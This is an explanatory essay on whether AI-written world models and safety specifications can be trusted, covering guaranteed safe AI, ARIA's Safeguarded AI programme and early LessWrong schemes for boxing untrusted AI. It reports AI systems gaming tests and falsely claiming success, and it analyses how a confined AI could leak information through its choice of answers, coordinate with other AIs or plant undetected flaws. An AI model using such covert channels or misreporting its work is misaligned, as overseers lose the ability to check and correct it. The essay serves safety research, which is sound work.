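# The circularity objection to AI-written safety proofs, and the replies to it

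## What an AI-written safety proof is, and why trusting one looks circular

A safety proof for an AI system is a mathematical argument that the system will stay within stated limits in every situation the proof covers. Engineers already write such proofs for aircraft controllers and small pieces of critical software. Some researchers have recently proposed extending the method to very capable AI systems. They expect AI to write much of the mathematics, because it would be too much for people to write unaided. The circularity objection is that relying on AI-written models and specifications assumes the alignment that the proof was meant to replace.

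An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intend, and misaligned if it competently pursues something else. Developers mostly look for misalignment by testing, but tests miss some cases. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. They add that a system that can recognise a test could behave well only during the test. Proofs are attractive because they cover cases that no tester thought of.

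### The three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of proposals in which an AI may act only with a quantitative safety guarantee relative to an explicit model of the world. ARIA, a British government agency, has funded a programme along these lines called Safeguarded AI. The design has three parts.

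The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. To produce the guarantee, the verifier has to establish that the AI's behaviour meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. In its strongest form, the guarantee comes with a proof certificate, a record of the argument detailed enough to be checked by a simple program called the proof checker.

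Finding a proof can take enormous ingenuity, while checking one takes patience and almost no intelligence. Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of a proof checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code, and people need to understand only those lines, however long or strange the proof. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had already drawn the consequence in *Provably safe systems* (2023): people can validate such proofs "independent of the alignment status of the AGIs which generated them". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work.)

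This is right about the proof itself, but not about the world model or the specification. A proof checker establishes that a conclusion follows from the model, but it cannot check whether the model accurately describes the river or the power grid. The model and the specification therefore belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold but that the proof does not check.

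### Six levels of world model, and who would write them

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked:

- Level 0: no explicit model. Assumptions about the world sit unstated in the training data and the code.
- Level 1: a trained simulator whose inner workings nobody can read.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system that generates causal models with probabilities attached. Developers test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to models people have made, such as those in the scientific literature.
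- Level 3: one or more such causal models, perhaps generated with machine learning, which human experts in the field have audited in full.
- Level 4: models that come with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the basic laws of physics.
- Level 5: no model, because the proof holds for every possible world.

Level 5 has a narrow use. Without a world model, one can prove only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, for example that a sorting program always returns a sorted list. Such a proof cannot show that the system will not hurt anyone, because that also depends on the world outside the program.

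People have written adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers, self-driving cars and epidemics. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people can write, entirely by hand, a model accurate enough for an AI that deals directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. They conclude that a machine must learn or generate the model in those cases. One option they suggest is for language models to write it as a probabilistic program, which is code that includes random quantities and that people can in principle read. They place the result at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. They also expect AI to propose and criticise safety specifications, for which they have a separate scale.

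Instead of being exact, the model can be a sound over-approximation, which allows everything the real system could do and perhaps more. For example, a model of a street could allow every path a pedestrian could take at up to running speed, rather than predict where the pedestrian will walk. The proof must then hold for all of those paths. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way in general. Such a model is much easier to write, but someone still has to know that it includes everything the real system could do.

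### The objection, premise by premise

Set out in full, the objection has five steps.

1. A guarantee is worth no more than its world model and safety specification.
2. In the domains that matter most, only advanced AI can write them.
3. A misaligned author could get them wrong in ways that reviewers miss.
4. So relying on the guarantee requires a prior reason to trust the author.
5. That trust is what the guarantee was meant to replace.

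Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that with a world model, a specification and a verifier, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify the behaviour of AI agents, warns that a certificate leads the public to expect safety, and that this expectation fails if the specification leaves something out. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) goes further and criticises guaranteed safe AI for having no way to handle the limits of what its model covers. That is too strong, since Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to include its own uncertainty, even where nobody can assign a probability, though whoever writes the model also has to write in that uncertainty.

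Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is fair. An outsider can dispute a written assumption, but an omission is harder to dispute because there is no line in the file to point to.

Premise 2 is less settled. In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one commenter judged a readable, sufficiently predictive world model "very likely to be totally unworkable even with vast amounts of AI labor". The commenter added that anyone who doubts that AI labour can safely do safety work should discount the plan accordingly, which comes close to the circularity objection. A defender of the plan replied that the model has to predict only the variables that matter for the specification, just as engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake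 of a given size without modelling the climate. The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that a safety-relevant variable can depend indirectly on almost anything. Both have a point, and how far premise 2 holds probably varies by domain.

Most of the support for premise 3 comes from the broader charge that people cannot leave AI to solve its own alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this charge in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of arguments first published in 2022. He argues that a powerful AI considers options that people do not, that its outputs take effect through a real world that people only partly understand, and that an AI that understands its own situation can choose what it shows in order to deceive. He concludes that if an AI output is powerful enough to secure the world, people could not check it before using it. In a 2025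 book, quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that "We'll just have AI solve the ASI alignment problem for us" is not how engineers talk when they respect a problem (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

Yudkowsky's argument is about plans and designs. It largely doesn't apply to proof certificates, because a small program can check one however clever its author is, but it does apply to world models, which describe a real world that people only partly understand.

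John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any deceit. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink, and knows too little to understand why this is impossible. Wentworth argues that people who outsource work they could not do themselves cannot tell good work from bad, so they don't notice when they have received bad work and have nothing to correct on the next attempt. A later review on the same page objects that validating an idea is easier than coming up with it. If that were mostly false, the reviewer points out, someone who did solve alignment could never convince anybody. This is a good objection when the thing to validate is on the page, but it is weaker for completeness, because confirming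 that a list leaves nothing out means searching for what is missing, which is close to writing the list again.

*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay by practitioners of formal methods, describes a small real case. They gave an early version of Google's Gemini a sorting routine with a deliberate bug and asked it to write a test. Gemini rewrote the routine correctly and reported a pass, which was true only of the rewritten version it had tested.

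Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it, and the step to premise 4 relies on this distinction. Reviewers who cannot assess a document by examining it can still consider how it was produced. If a human colleague wrote it, they usually have good evidence of an honest effort. Carlsmith thinks such evidence may be harder to get for an AI, and reviewers must rely on it more when they can learn less from the document itself.

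### A water-treatment plant

Dalrymple and colleagues name water supply among the infrastructure they hope to secure. Suppose a town lets an AI system control the dosing at its water-treatment plant. The specification requires each of forty chemicals to stay below its own limit at all times. A second AI has written the world model, which covers the range of river water that may come in, the pumps and tanks, and the reactions among the chemicals. The verifier produces a certificate that the controller meets the specification for any inflow the model allows, and the proof checker accepts it.

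The model omits one reaction. In warm water, the disinfectant combines with a compound from farm run-off and forms a toxic by-product, which is not among the forty. In August the controller doses the water exactly as the proof allows, and people fall ill.

No step of the proof is wrong, and every chemical on the list is below its limit. The plant's readings may even look better than expected, because the missing reaction uses up two of the listed chemicals. If the model sets only upper bounds, as a sound over-approximation may, low readings do not contradict it.

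Fixing this requires changing both the specification and the model. If the town adds a limit for the by-product to the specification but leaves the model as it is, the verifier will prove that the by-product never appears, since nothing in the model produces it. If someone adds the reaction to the model but leaves the specification as it is, the proof will still succeed, because the specification sets no limit on the by-product. A level 4 model, grounded in physics, would not be enough either. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that the laws of physics do not supply.

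### Honest error and sabotage

The file doesn't show why the reaction is missing. The AI may have learned chemistry from sources that rarely mention it. The AI may have omitted the reaction because a simpler model was easier to prove things about and its training had rewarded finished proofs. Or it may have wanted the controller to cause harm. The harm to the townspeople is the same in each case, but the cases differ in what else is likely to be wrong with the file and which checks would find it.

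*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that undetected errors are enough to make a safety programme fail, even without sabotage by AIs that secretly pursue their own goals. Its main concern is tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. When developers train AI on human approval, they remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they overlook, so the remaining mistakes collect where reviewers are least likely to look.

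Some behaviour fits neither description. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures from 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. An AI can behave this way without plotting against anyone. It would still be a liability as the author of a world model, and premise 3 applies to it about as well as to a saboteur. The objection therefore covers more than the word "misaligned" suggests, and evidence that an AI has no hidden goal answers only part of it.

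### What the bound (1 − ε)^n assumes

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a way to quantify how an imperfect model weakens the guarantee. Suppose the specification covers n steps, and there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, given that it was right at every earlier step. Then the model is right throughout with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The proof applies whenever the model is right throughout, so the system meets its specification in the real world with at least that probability.

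With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the lower bound is about 0.37. If the plant's controller acts once a minute, a thousand steps take less than seventeen hours. The true probability of safety may be far higher than the bound, because a wrong step doesn't necessarily hurt anyone. But to raise the bound to 0.99 over the same thousand steps, ε would have to be about one in 100,000. Over a year of one-minute steps, it would have to be about one in 52 million.

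This assumes that ε limits the chance of error at each step given that every earlier step went well. A limit on the average error rate is not enough. Suppose an author arranges for the model to fail exactly once in every thousand steps, at a random step. Each step still has a 0.001 probability of error, but the chance of completing all thousand without an error is zero.

The value of ε also depends on how engineers test the model. If they compare it with the plant for 10,000 minutes and find no mismatch, a standard rule of thumb lets them put the error rate below about 0.0003 with 95% confidence, for minutes like the ones they tested. If they tested in winter, that figure doesn't apply to August, when the model is wrong for days on end. An honest author might leave such a gap by accident, and training on human approval makes this more likely. An author who wants a gap, and can guess how the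 engineers will test, will put it in conditions they don't test.

If the author might deliberately plant a flaw, the sensible estimate of failure is the probability that it did so and the reviewers missed it. Dividing the task into steps doesn't reduce that probability, and neither does improving the proof. The probability depends on how good the reviewers are and how far one trusts the author, so estimating it requires assuming a level of trust in the author, which was the point in question.

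### Circle, regress or matter of degree

The argument is truly circular when an AI writes the world model for its own certification. The guarantee that the AI is safe then depends on a document that is reliable only if the AI is safe. If a misaligned version could have produced an equally acceptable certificate, the certificate is not evidence that the AI is safe or unsafe. Much the same problem arises when two copies of one AI certify each other.

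Most actual plans form a regress rather than a circle. In the plan Bowkis and colleagues examine, Agent 0 helps produce the evidence that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and the chain continues up to systems far beyond human ability. This involves no fallacy, but people need other grounds for trusting the first agent, and an error at one step can pass to all the later ones. Bowkis and colleagues state that the plan requires Agent 0 not to be scheming.

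Relying on the guarantee may also require some trust in its author, but much less than the guarantee provides. An AI that only drafts a list of reactions for chemists to read needs less trust than one that runs the pumps unwatched. Carlsmith similarly argues that automating alignment research safely is easier than solving the whole alignment problem and would help greatly in solving it. There is some evidence that AI can do part of the work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that automated researchers made progress on ten known failures, and compares them with 28 people experienced in AI safety. However, public benchmarks or automated auditing tools could measure success on all ten, and the paper cautions that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Writing a complete world model is much more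 like that open-ended research.

On this reading, the objection raises the question of how much trust an AI-written safety proof requires and how much it provides, rather than refuting such proofs. Each of the main replies denies a particular premise.

| Reply | Premise it denies | What its defenders must then show |
|---|---|---|
| Start from weaker or narrower systems | 2, that only advanced AI can write the documents; or 5, that trust in the author is the same trust the guarantee replaces | Trust in a weak system carries over to the stronger one it helps to build |
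| Use checks that work even if the author lies | 3, that errors get past review | The checks reach the model and the specification as well as the proof |
| Build an author with no goals of its own | 3, that the author may be misaligned | Such an author is possible, and its honest errors are tolerable |
| Use several independent authors | 4, that reliance requires trust in the author | The authors do not share a fault |
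| Have people approve the specification | 3, that reviewers miss the errors | People can recognise a wrong definition, or a missing line |

None of these replies is an outright denial of premise 1. Run-time monitoring, which Dalrymple and colleagues recommend alongside the proof, comes closest. The system checks for signs that its world model is inaccurate and switches to a trustworthy backup if it finds any. A plant with such a monitor could stay safe even with a wrong model, provided the error shows up in something the plant measures.

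## An early version: asking a confined, untrusted AI to design a Friendly one

The idea of using an untrusted AI to produce a safe one is older than guaranteed safe AI. An early version appeared in December 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum whose members called an AI Friendly if its goals were broadly in harmony with what people want. Nobody knew how to build a Friendly AI. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent alignment researcher, suggested confining an Unfriendly AI and making it design a Friendly one.

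### Hal and the arbiter

Christiano imagines a self-improving AI called Hal, which is clever enough to design a Friendly AI but would probably destroy the world if it got loose. Its operators give it all the information it wants and a couple of hours. Hal must then output a version of itself that is "certifiably friendly", meaning that a program, which Christiano calls the arbiter, can verify its friendliness automatically.

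Hal's output might manipulate anyone who reads it. Even running Hal is risky, because computers give off heat and radiation, and it is hard to say what a superintelligence could do with them. Christiano's solution is fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. The procedure has five steps:

1. The operators run Hal in encrypted form, well away from the secret key.
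2. Hal writes the code of its proposed AI to an output channel, which is also encrypted.
3. The operators destroy Hal.
4. The arbiter tests the code while it is still encrypted, and the operators decrypt a single bit, pass or fail.
5. After a fail they do nothing. After a pass they run the new AI, still encrypted, and decrypt only its output.

If Hal could affect the outside world in any way that a computer could detect, the effect would distinguish an encrypted Hal from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption. The quarantine is therefore about as strong as the encryption, as long as the key doesn't leak by some physical route.

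The friendliness test has no such backing. Christiano assumes that researchers have one, and told a sceptical commenter that it was the weak point of the scheme. Others in the discussion added that the test could safely reject some Friendly AIs but must never accept an Unfriendly one, since Hal would be looking for an Unfriendly AI that would pass.

Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that people would have such a test while still being unable to build a Friendly AI directly. He was working on proofs himself, but they would preserve the programmers' intent in an AI that starts out fairly stupid, in the hands of fairly trustworthy people, and then rewrites itself a billion times. They would not work on a finished AI from a hostile superintelligence. "The good intentions of the programmers are still necessary, and assumed," he wrote. Although he advocated proofs, his argument here is close to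 the circularity objection.

A reply to Yudkowsky argued that he underestimated how much a superintelligence could help by writing the proof itself. On this view, the missing piece is a formal language expressive enough to describe friendliness. The reply conceded that creating such a language might be as hard as the original problem, so even in 2010 the specification was the part that nobody knew how to delegate to the AI.

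One commenter proposed avoiding the automatic test by having the AI write a textbook on Friendliness, with exercises, so that people could build a Friendly AI themselves and understand why it worked. Christiano thought this gave an untrusted AI far too powerful a channel. Another commenter asked how confident readers could be of spotting a gap that a superintelligence had glossed over. A third argued that "The problem isn't proving the theorems, it's choosing the axioms," and would not have trusted such a textbook even from well-meaning human experts.

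### Questions for a hostile genie

A proof checker can fully test whether a mathematical proof is valid. But a valid proof can still be dangerous to read, because its author may have chosen it from among many valid proofs to carry a hidden message. Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) describes a way to remove that choice.

The AI is now a genie in a bottle, with a filter between it and the operator. The operator wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The genie gives its proof to the filter, which tells the operator only whether the proof is valid. The filter always reports after exactly ten minutes, so the genie cannot signal through the timing of the report. The operator frees a genie that delivers a valid proof and destroys one that doesn't.

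To recover the proof itself, the operator puts a series of questions to fresh genies. The operator first asks whether they can find a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until a genie succeeds. The operator then asks whether they can find a proof of that length that begins with 0 or, if not, with 1, and determines the remaining bits the same way. The result is the shortest proof the genies could find, and the first in dictionary order among those of that length, so no genie chooses it. Christiano also gives a faster method, which would extract a proof a trillion symbols long in about 80 questions. Finding the length takes about 40 questions, and finding how many random constraints will leave only one proof takes another 40.

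The scheme assumes that every genie cares about its own release more than anything a later genie might do. In the comments on the same post, Yudkowsky objected that the genies could coordinate without communicating, because each could predict what the others would do in its position. A commenter called jsteinhardt suggested that the genies could all deny having an innocent proof until the search arrived at one with a harmful message in it. Christiano answered that a genie with suitable goals, such as one that cares only whether someone presses its reward button before its punishment button, would gain nothing by this. He later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

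### An adviser that wants nothing

Christiano had treated the AI as an enemy, but in May 2012 Holden Karnofsky argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that people could build an AI that was not an enemy. Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was explaining why it did not recommend the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI.

Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents. Both work out which action would score best on some measure, but an agent then carries it out, while a tool displays the result and the reasoning for a person to consider. Google Maps is a tool, and it has no goal that would be served by tricking users into taking a particular route. A very capable AI in tool mode, he wrote, could help people think through the problem of Friendly AI "without any reason to fear being purposefully misled". He thus rejects the assumption of a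 misaligned author in premise 3 of the circularity objection.

Karnofsky had much less faith in proofs. He imagined that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument that an AI was Friendly, and he still put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if they switched the AI on. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who feared that the proof, or its formal definition of safety, would turn out to be wrong, as often happens in cryptography. Karnofsky added that the AI's model of the world might contain a flaw that showed only after the AI had changed its surroundings. He wanted people to experiment with tools first.

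Yudkowsky replied that the English phrase "just give advice" is not exact enough for a program. To advise well, an AI has to predict how the user will respond to each possible explanation, and then choose one by some criterion. Two possible criteria cause problems even if the AI has no ill will toward the user. If the criterion is how good the outcome will be, the AI may say something false because it leads the user to act well. If the AI is rewarded for accurate predictions, the problem is that a prediction can make itself come true. For example, a patient who hears that death is certain may give up on treatment.

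Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the AI's advice. If an AI offers a DNA sequence for a protein that it says cures cancer, people cannot confirm for themselves that the protein will fold as promised. The AI's answers to the philosophical questions behind Friendliness would be even harder to check. Deep Blue's programmers could rely on its chess without knowing its moves in advance, because they understood exactly what the program was doing. Yudkowsky saw no comparable way to know that an AI's philosophical answers were right without already having the answers.

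In a follow-up discussion, Karnofsky was more optimistic about making an AI's reasoning readable, because a good interface often achieves this for ordinary software. Yudkowsky pointed to the program that won a million-dollar prize for predicting Netflix users' ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought people would struggle to work out why it made a particular prediction. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good tools for working that out.

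The two disagreed less about proofs. Yudkowsky agreed that safety depends mostly on proving the right thing. But he thought 90% was far too pessimistic, because human values are complicated, though not infinitely so.

An adviser with no wish to deceive can still make mistakes. The comparison with Google Maps obscures this because drivers soon find out if a route is bad, while the town with the faulty world model would not discover the fault until August.

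### At most one bit

In a 2010 addition to *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano noted that people could safely ask a confined AI for the solution to a problem with a unique and verifiably correct answer. This works whatever the AI's goals are. When jsteinhardt pointed out how the genies might conspire, one remedy he suggested was to ask only questions of this kind.

Suppose the task is to list the prime factors of a large number in increasing order. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one such list. A simple program can multiply the factors together, confirm that each is prime, and block everything except the correct list. The AI can then give the right list or give nothing, so it controls at most one bit of information, whatever its goals, provided that the program reports at a fixed time.

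Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, restated the idea in 2025 in a wider defence of guaranteed safe AI. To address the worry about steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking output, she proposed requiring proofs that the AI's solution is correct and that it is the only one. Where this is too difficult, she suggested limiting the entropy of the AI's choice, which measures how much information the choice can carry.

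If there are N acceptable answers, an AI can convey at most log₂ N bits by choosing among them. Suppose the water-treatment plant has ten pairs of identical pumps, and the engineers ask an AI which pump in each pair to run tomorrow. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally good schedules, so the AI can convey up to 10 bits through its choice. (If the AI can also refuse, the limit rises only to log₂ 1,025 bits.) Ten bits are enough to send any two letters of the alphabet to an accomplice who knows the code. A schedule a day for a year would carry 3,650 bits, or about 450 characters of ordinary text.

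Here the engineers can remove the choice by always requiring the lower-numbered pump. Removing it is harder when they cannot list the possible answers themselves. A commenter suggested that the genie could prove that its answer was the shortest, but Christiano replied that even people able to prove the Riemann hypothesis probably couldn't show that their proof was the shortest.

The engineers could also use random constraints. If each one rules out half the answers on average, ten of them reduce 1,024 answers to about one. Sometimes no answer will survive, and the engineers can't tell whether that has happened or the AI is refusing to answer. If they respond by drawing new constraints, the AI can keep refusing until it likes the answer that is left. Over ten draws, even if no draw leaves more than one answer, the AI has eleven possible outcomes to choose from, or about 3.5 bits.

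Ammann's weaker version can still be useful. Suppose one of the 1,024 schedules would wreck the plant in a way the checks miss. An AI that can choose any schedule can pick that one every time. If the engineers first cut the list to four at random, the AI has 2 bits of choice left, and the bad schedule will be on the list only once in 256 attempts on average.

This helps only if harmful answers are rare among those that pass. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano acknowledged that almost all cancer cures might also wipe out humanity. An operator who asked for a cure would then probably get a deadly one, even if the AI had no influence over the choice.

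### Many acceptable models

A world model has far more acceptable versions than a pumping schedule does. Suppose the plant's model sets an upper bound on how much of each of the forty chemicals the river can carry, and that eight values for each bound would be both cautious enough and useful. There are then 8⁴⁰ acceptable models, so the author can encode 120 bits in its choice of bounds. Its choice of which reactions to include would add more.

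The engineers could demand a standard form, with the equations in a fixed order and every bound rounded up to the next step on a fixed scale. This would leave little room for hidden messages, but it wouldn't restore the missing reaction. Whether the model includes the reaction is a single bit, and that bit is enough to poison the town if reviewers would accept the model either way.

An AI that writes the world model also cannot simply prove that its model is the only correct one. The proof would need a formal definition of "correct", which for a world model would be the accurate description of the river and the plant that the engineers were asking for. A proof that only one specification is acceptable would likewise need a prior definition of harm. Christiano's arbiter had the same gap. Uniqueness can restrain an AI that works from a given model and specification, but does little to restrain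 one that writes them. Ammann applies uniqueness to solutions, and would keep human experts in charge of the world model, with narrow AI systems assisting them.

Some readers of Ammann's defence still doubted that much useful work would qualify. One, who had studied program synthesis, asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used such AIs only where they could verify soundness and uniqueness. The commenter also asked how anyone would write a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it. The question is fair, because Ammann's proposal is meant for AIs that may be capable of such manipulation. Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible" and asked for a demonstration project.

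Omohundro was much more hopeful. He argued that an AI that accepts only formal problem statements and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved, but somebody would still have to write the problem statement.

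## The Safeguarded AI programme: which parts it trusted, and how that changed

ARIA's £59m Safeguarded AI programme is the fullest attempt so far to settle who should write the problem statement. Its founding director, David Dalrymple, was first author of the paper that named guaranteed safe AI. His plan let AI of any strength search for proofs, since a checker would catch invalid ones. Weaker AIs would draft the models and specifications, which people would review. In 2025 and 2026 the programme gave up parts of this plan, largely because general-purpose AI was improving faster than Dalrymple had expected.

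### The Open Agency Architecture

The plan began as a 2022 post, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which Dalrymple published under the online name davidad. In it, one group of AI services learns a model of how the world works and helps people say what they want, while other services plan and others act in real time. This separation lets people inspect the world model before any service plans with it.

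The proposal rests on four hypotheses:

- People can fully understand a world model that is accurate enough to be useful, in the way they understand existing science.
- They can find measurable features of the future that make catastrophe unlikely as long as all of them stay near zero.
- An algorithm can prove that a trained AI keeps them there.
- Developers can limit an AI's planning to a fixed period, so that it doesn't lock in its choices for good.

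Dalrymple expected any failure of these to show up before deployment, making the plan unsuccessful but not catastrophic. That is doubtful for the first one, because people can believe they understand a model that leaves something out.

The third hypothesis contains the idea that shaped the later programme. Very capable AI would speed up the proof by supplying heuristics, or educated guesses about where to look. These could affect how much computation the checker needed, but not whether its result was correct. Branch and bound, one of the methods Dalrymple mentions, shows how this is possible.

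Suppose the engineers at the water-treatment plant want to prove that a by-product never exceeds 0.3 units. The model gives its level as x(1 − x), where x is the dose as a fraction of the maximum. For doses between a and b, the level cannot exceed b(1 − a). Over the full range from 0 to 1 that bound is 1, which is too high to prove the limit. So the algorithm halves the range, works out the bound for each half, and keeps halving any part whose bound is still above 0.3. It finishes with eight parts. An AI with worse judgement might cut the range into sixteen equal parts, which proves the same thing with twice as many parts. If the limit were 0.2, no way of cutting the range would give a proof, because the level at x = 0.5 is 0.25.

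An AI that picks where to cut the range can waste time, but it cannot get a false claim accepted. davidad adds that these choices would be a poor way for AIs to coordinate with one another or seek power. But the formula x(1 − x) came from the world model. If the formula is wrong, the algorithm will prove something untrue about the water no matter how it cuts the range.

Dalrymple relied on human understanding for the world model. An AI may learn more from the data than people can understand, but the developers put only what people understand into the model and discard the rest. He thought this would work for world models but not for controllers, because even in a game with rules as simple as Go's, the best play is beyond human understanding. He also warned reviewers not to read a language model's summary in place of the formal text, since such summaries are often untrue.

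One commenter replied that the hard part of alignment is building a system that gains understanding people lack without killing them, and that this difficulty would arise while the AI was building the model. Dalrymple answered that the modelling would mostly consolidate existing science, and that the superhuman ingenuity would go into engineering, which could then be checked against the model. This is a good reply to premise 2 of the circularity objection, the claim that only advanced AI can write the documents, but it works only where the science exists. Another commenter noted that an AI strong enough to find a plan that satisfies the theorem also puts adversarial pressure on the theorem. A powerful search for plans that score well under the model may well find any gap in it.

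### The gatekeeper, step by step

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, turned the sketch into a workflow that he called a gatekeeper:

1. Groups of people discuss the risks and benefits of an application. An AI turns the discussion into patches, or proposed changes, to the safety specification.
2. Other AIs draft patches to the world model from scientific papers, measurements and conversations with scientists.
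3. People audit every patch, as programmers review one another's code, before it enters the full specification.
4. A further AI searches for a proof that the system to be deployed meets that specification. A training loop adjusts the system until it is provable.
5. A proof checker, itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the proof certificate. The system is deployed only if the checker accepts.

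Dalrymple's diagram limits the AIs in the first two steps to "roughly human-level", while those in step 4 are "potentially strongly superhuman". The difference follows from how their work is checked. A small program can catch a false proof however capable the AI that wrote it, but only people can catch a false model, and they have a better chance if the AI that wrote it is no cleverer than they are.

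All of these AIs begin as copies of a pretrained frontier model, which developers adapt to each job. A fault in the original could therefore survive in both the AI that drafts the world model and the AI that searches for the proof. The checker protects against the fault in the AI that searches for the proof, while the cap on ability and the auditors protect against it in the AI that drafts the world model.

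Dalrymple calls the audited models the "root of trust" for certification, a computer security term for the component that everything else relies on and nothing else checks. He argues that teams of people must audit any model that a proof treats as the truth about what can happen. This is why so much of the programme went into designing a modelling language that both people and proof software can read.

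He also chose the early applications to make auditing easier. In a suitable area, scientists broadly agree on how things work, they can measure what matters, and small disturbances don't make the predictions unreliable. The problem should be hard because "there's just a lot of moving parts", as in an electricity grid, so that AI saves people labour without having to supply knowledge they lack. Even so, according to a footnote on modelling crime and social outcomes, the parameters and structure of a fully transparent model "can encode bias in hard-to-notice ways". A list of forty upper bounds on river chemicals can hide bias in the same way.

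In a later edition of the thesis, Dalrymple relaxed the requirement for proven bounds. The programme would also accept AI systems that estimate the probability of harm, provided that they are trained adversarially and their estimates are guaranteed to become correct in the limit. This guarantee doesn't bound the error of any particular estimate, so anyone who acts on one has to trust the estimator as well as the model. A proof checker would have made it unnecessary to trust the estimator.

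### The sample specification

Dalrymple gives an example of what a safety specification might look like:

E_{ω∼Ω} ( ∃v:V Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

ω is one way that everything outside the AI's control, such as the weather and the state of the river, might turn out, and Ω is the distribution over these possibilities. V is the set of people the model covers, and v is one of them. S is the slot in the world model where a controller goes. The first half of the bracket is true if v comes to harm with the AI in control. The second half is true if v would have been unharmed in the same circumstances had the AI done nothing. E takes the average over ω, and because the bracket is either true or false, this average is the probability that it is true.

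In words, there must be less than a one in 10,000 chance that the AI harms anyone who would otherwise have been fine.

An auditor at the water-treatment plant would have to check what period each ω in this line covers. The limit is strict if each ω covers a year of operation, but if it covers a day, the specification allows about a 3.6% chance of harming someone over a year. The comparison with doing nothing is a more serious problem. A plant that does nothing sends out untreated water, and the formula doesn't count anyone whom that water would have made ill, even if the AI's by-product poisons them. If the untreated water would harm everybody, the AI meets the specification whatever it does. Comparing the AI with the town's existing manual dosing would avoid this. The whole formula also depends on the definition of "Harmed", which someone writes in the same modelling language.

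### Models that allow too much

Much of the argument about the programme concerned whether anyone could write a good enough model of a real setting. The defence relies on sound over-approximation, which means that a model may include things that can't happen as long as it includes everything that can. Ammann, who was the programme's technical specialist when she published her 2025 defence, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50, which can be accurate without being exact.

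Probabilities can be handled in the same way, by giving a range and proving the result for the worst case. Suppose the model assumes that farm run-off reaches the river on 1% to 5% of August days, and that the controller would poison someone on at most one run-off day in 1,000. The worst-case daily risk is 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000, which is within a daily limit of 10 in 100,000. If run-off actually occurs on 15% of days, the risk could be 15 in 100,000, so the guarantee could be false even though the proof has no mistake in it. A very cautious author might allow for run-off every day, but the worst case would then be 100 in 100,000, and the verifier could not certify the controller.

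So the model has to be wide enough to cover what the real system might do, but narrow enough that a useful controller can still be proved safe. Widening a sound model never makes it unsound, so an untrusted AI that proposes wider ranges can at worst stop a useful controller from being approved. Reviewers could concentrate on changes that narrow the model and on anything it leaves out.

Andrew Dickson, one of the critics Ammann was answering, doubted that such models would cover the dangers that matter. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had proved that the lander's software would not fail because of certain internal bugs. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, and the proof did not cover the rest. He predicted that guarantees about AI in the physical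 world would at best cover rough approximations over short periods.

Ammann didn't think short periods were much of a drawback, because a system could run for a fixed time and then shut down or switch to a safe mode unless someone had verified it again. She also pointed to run-time monitors as a second defence in case the model was wrong.

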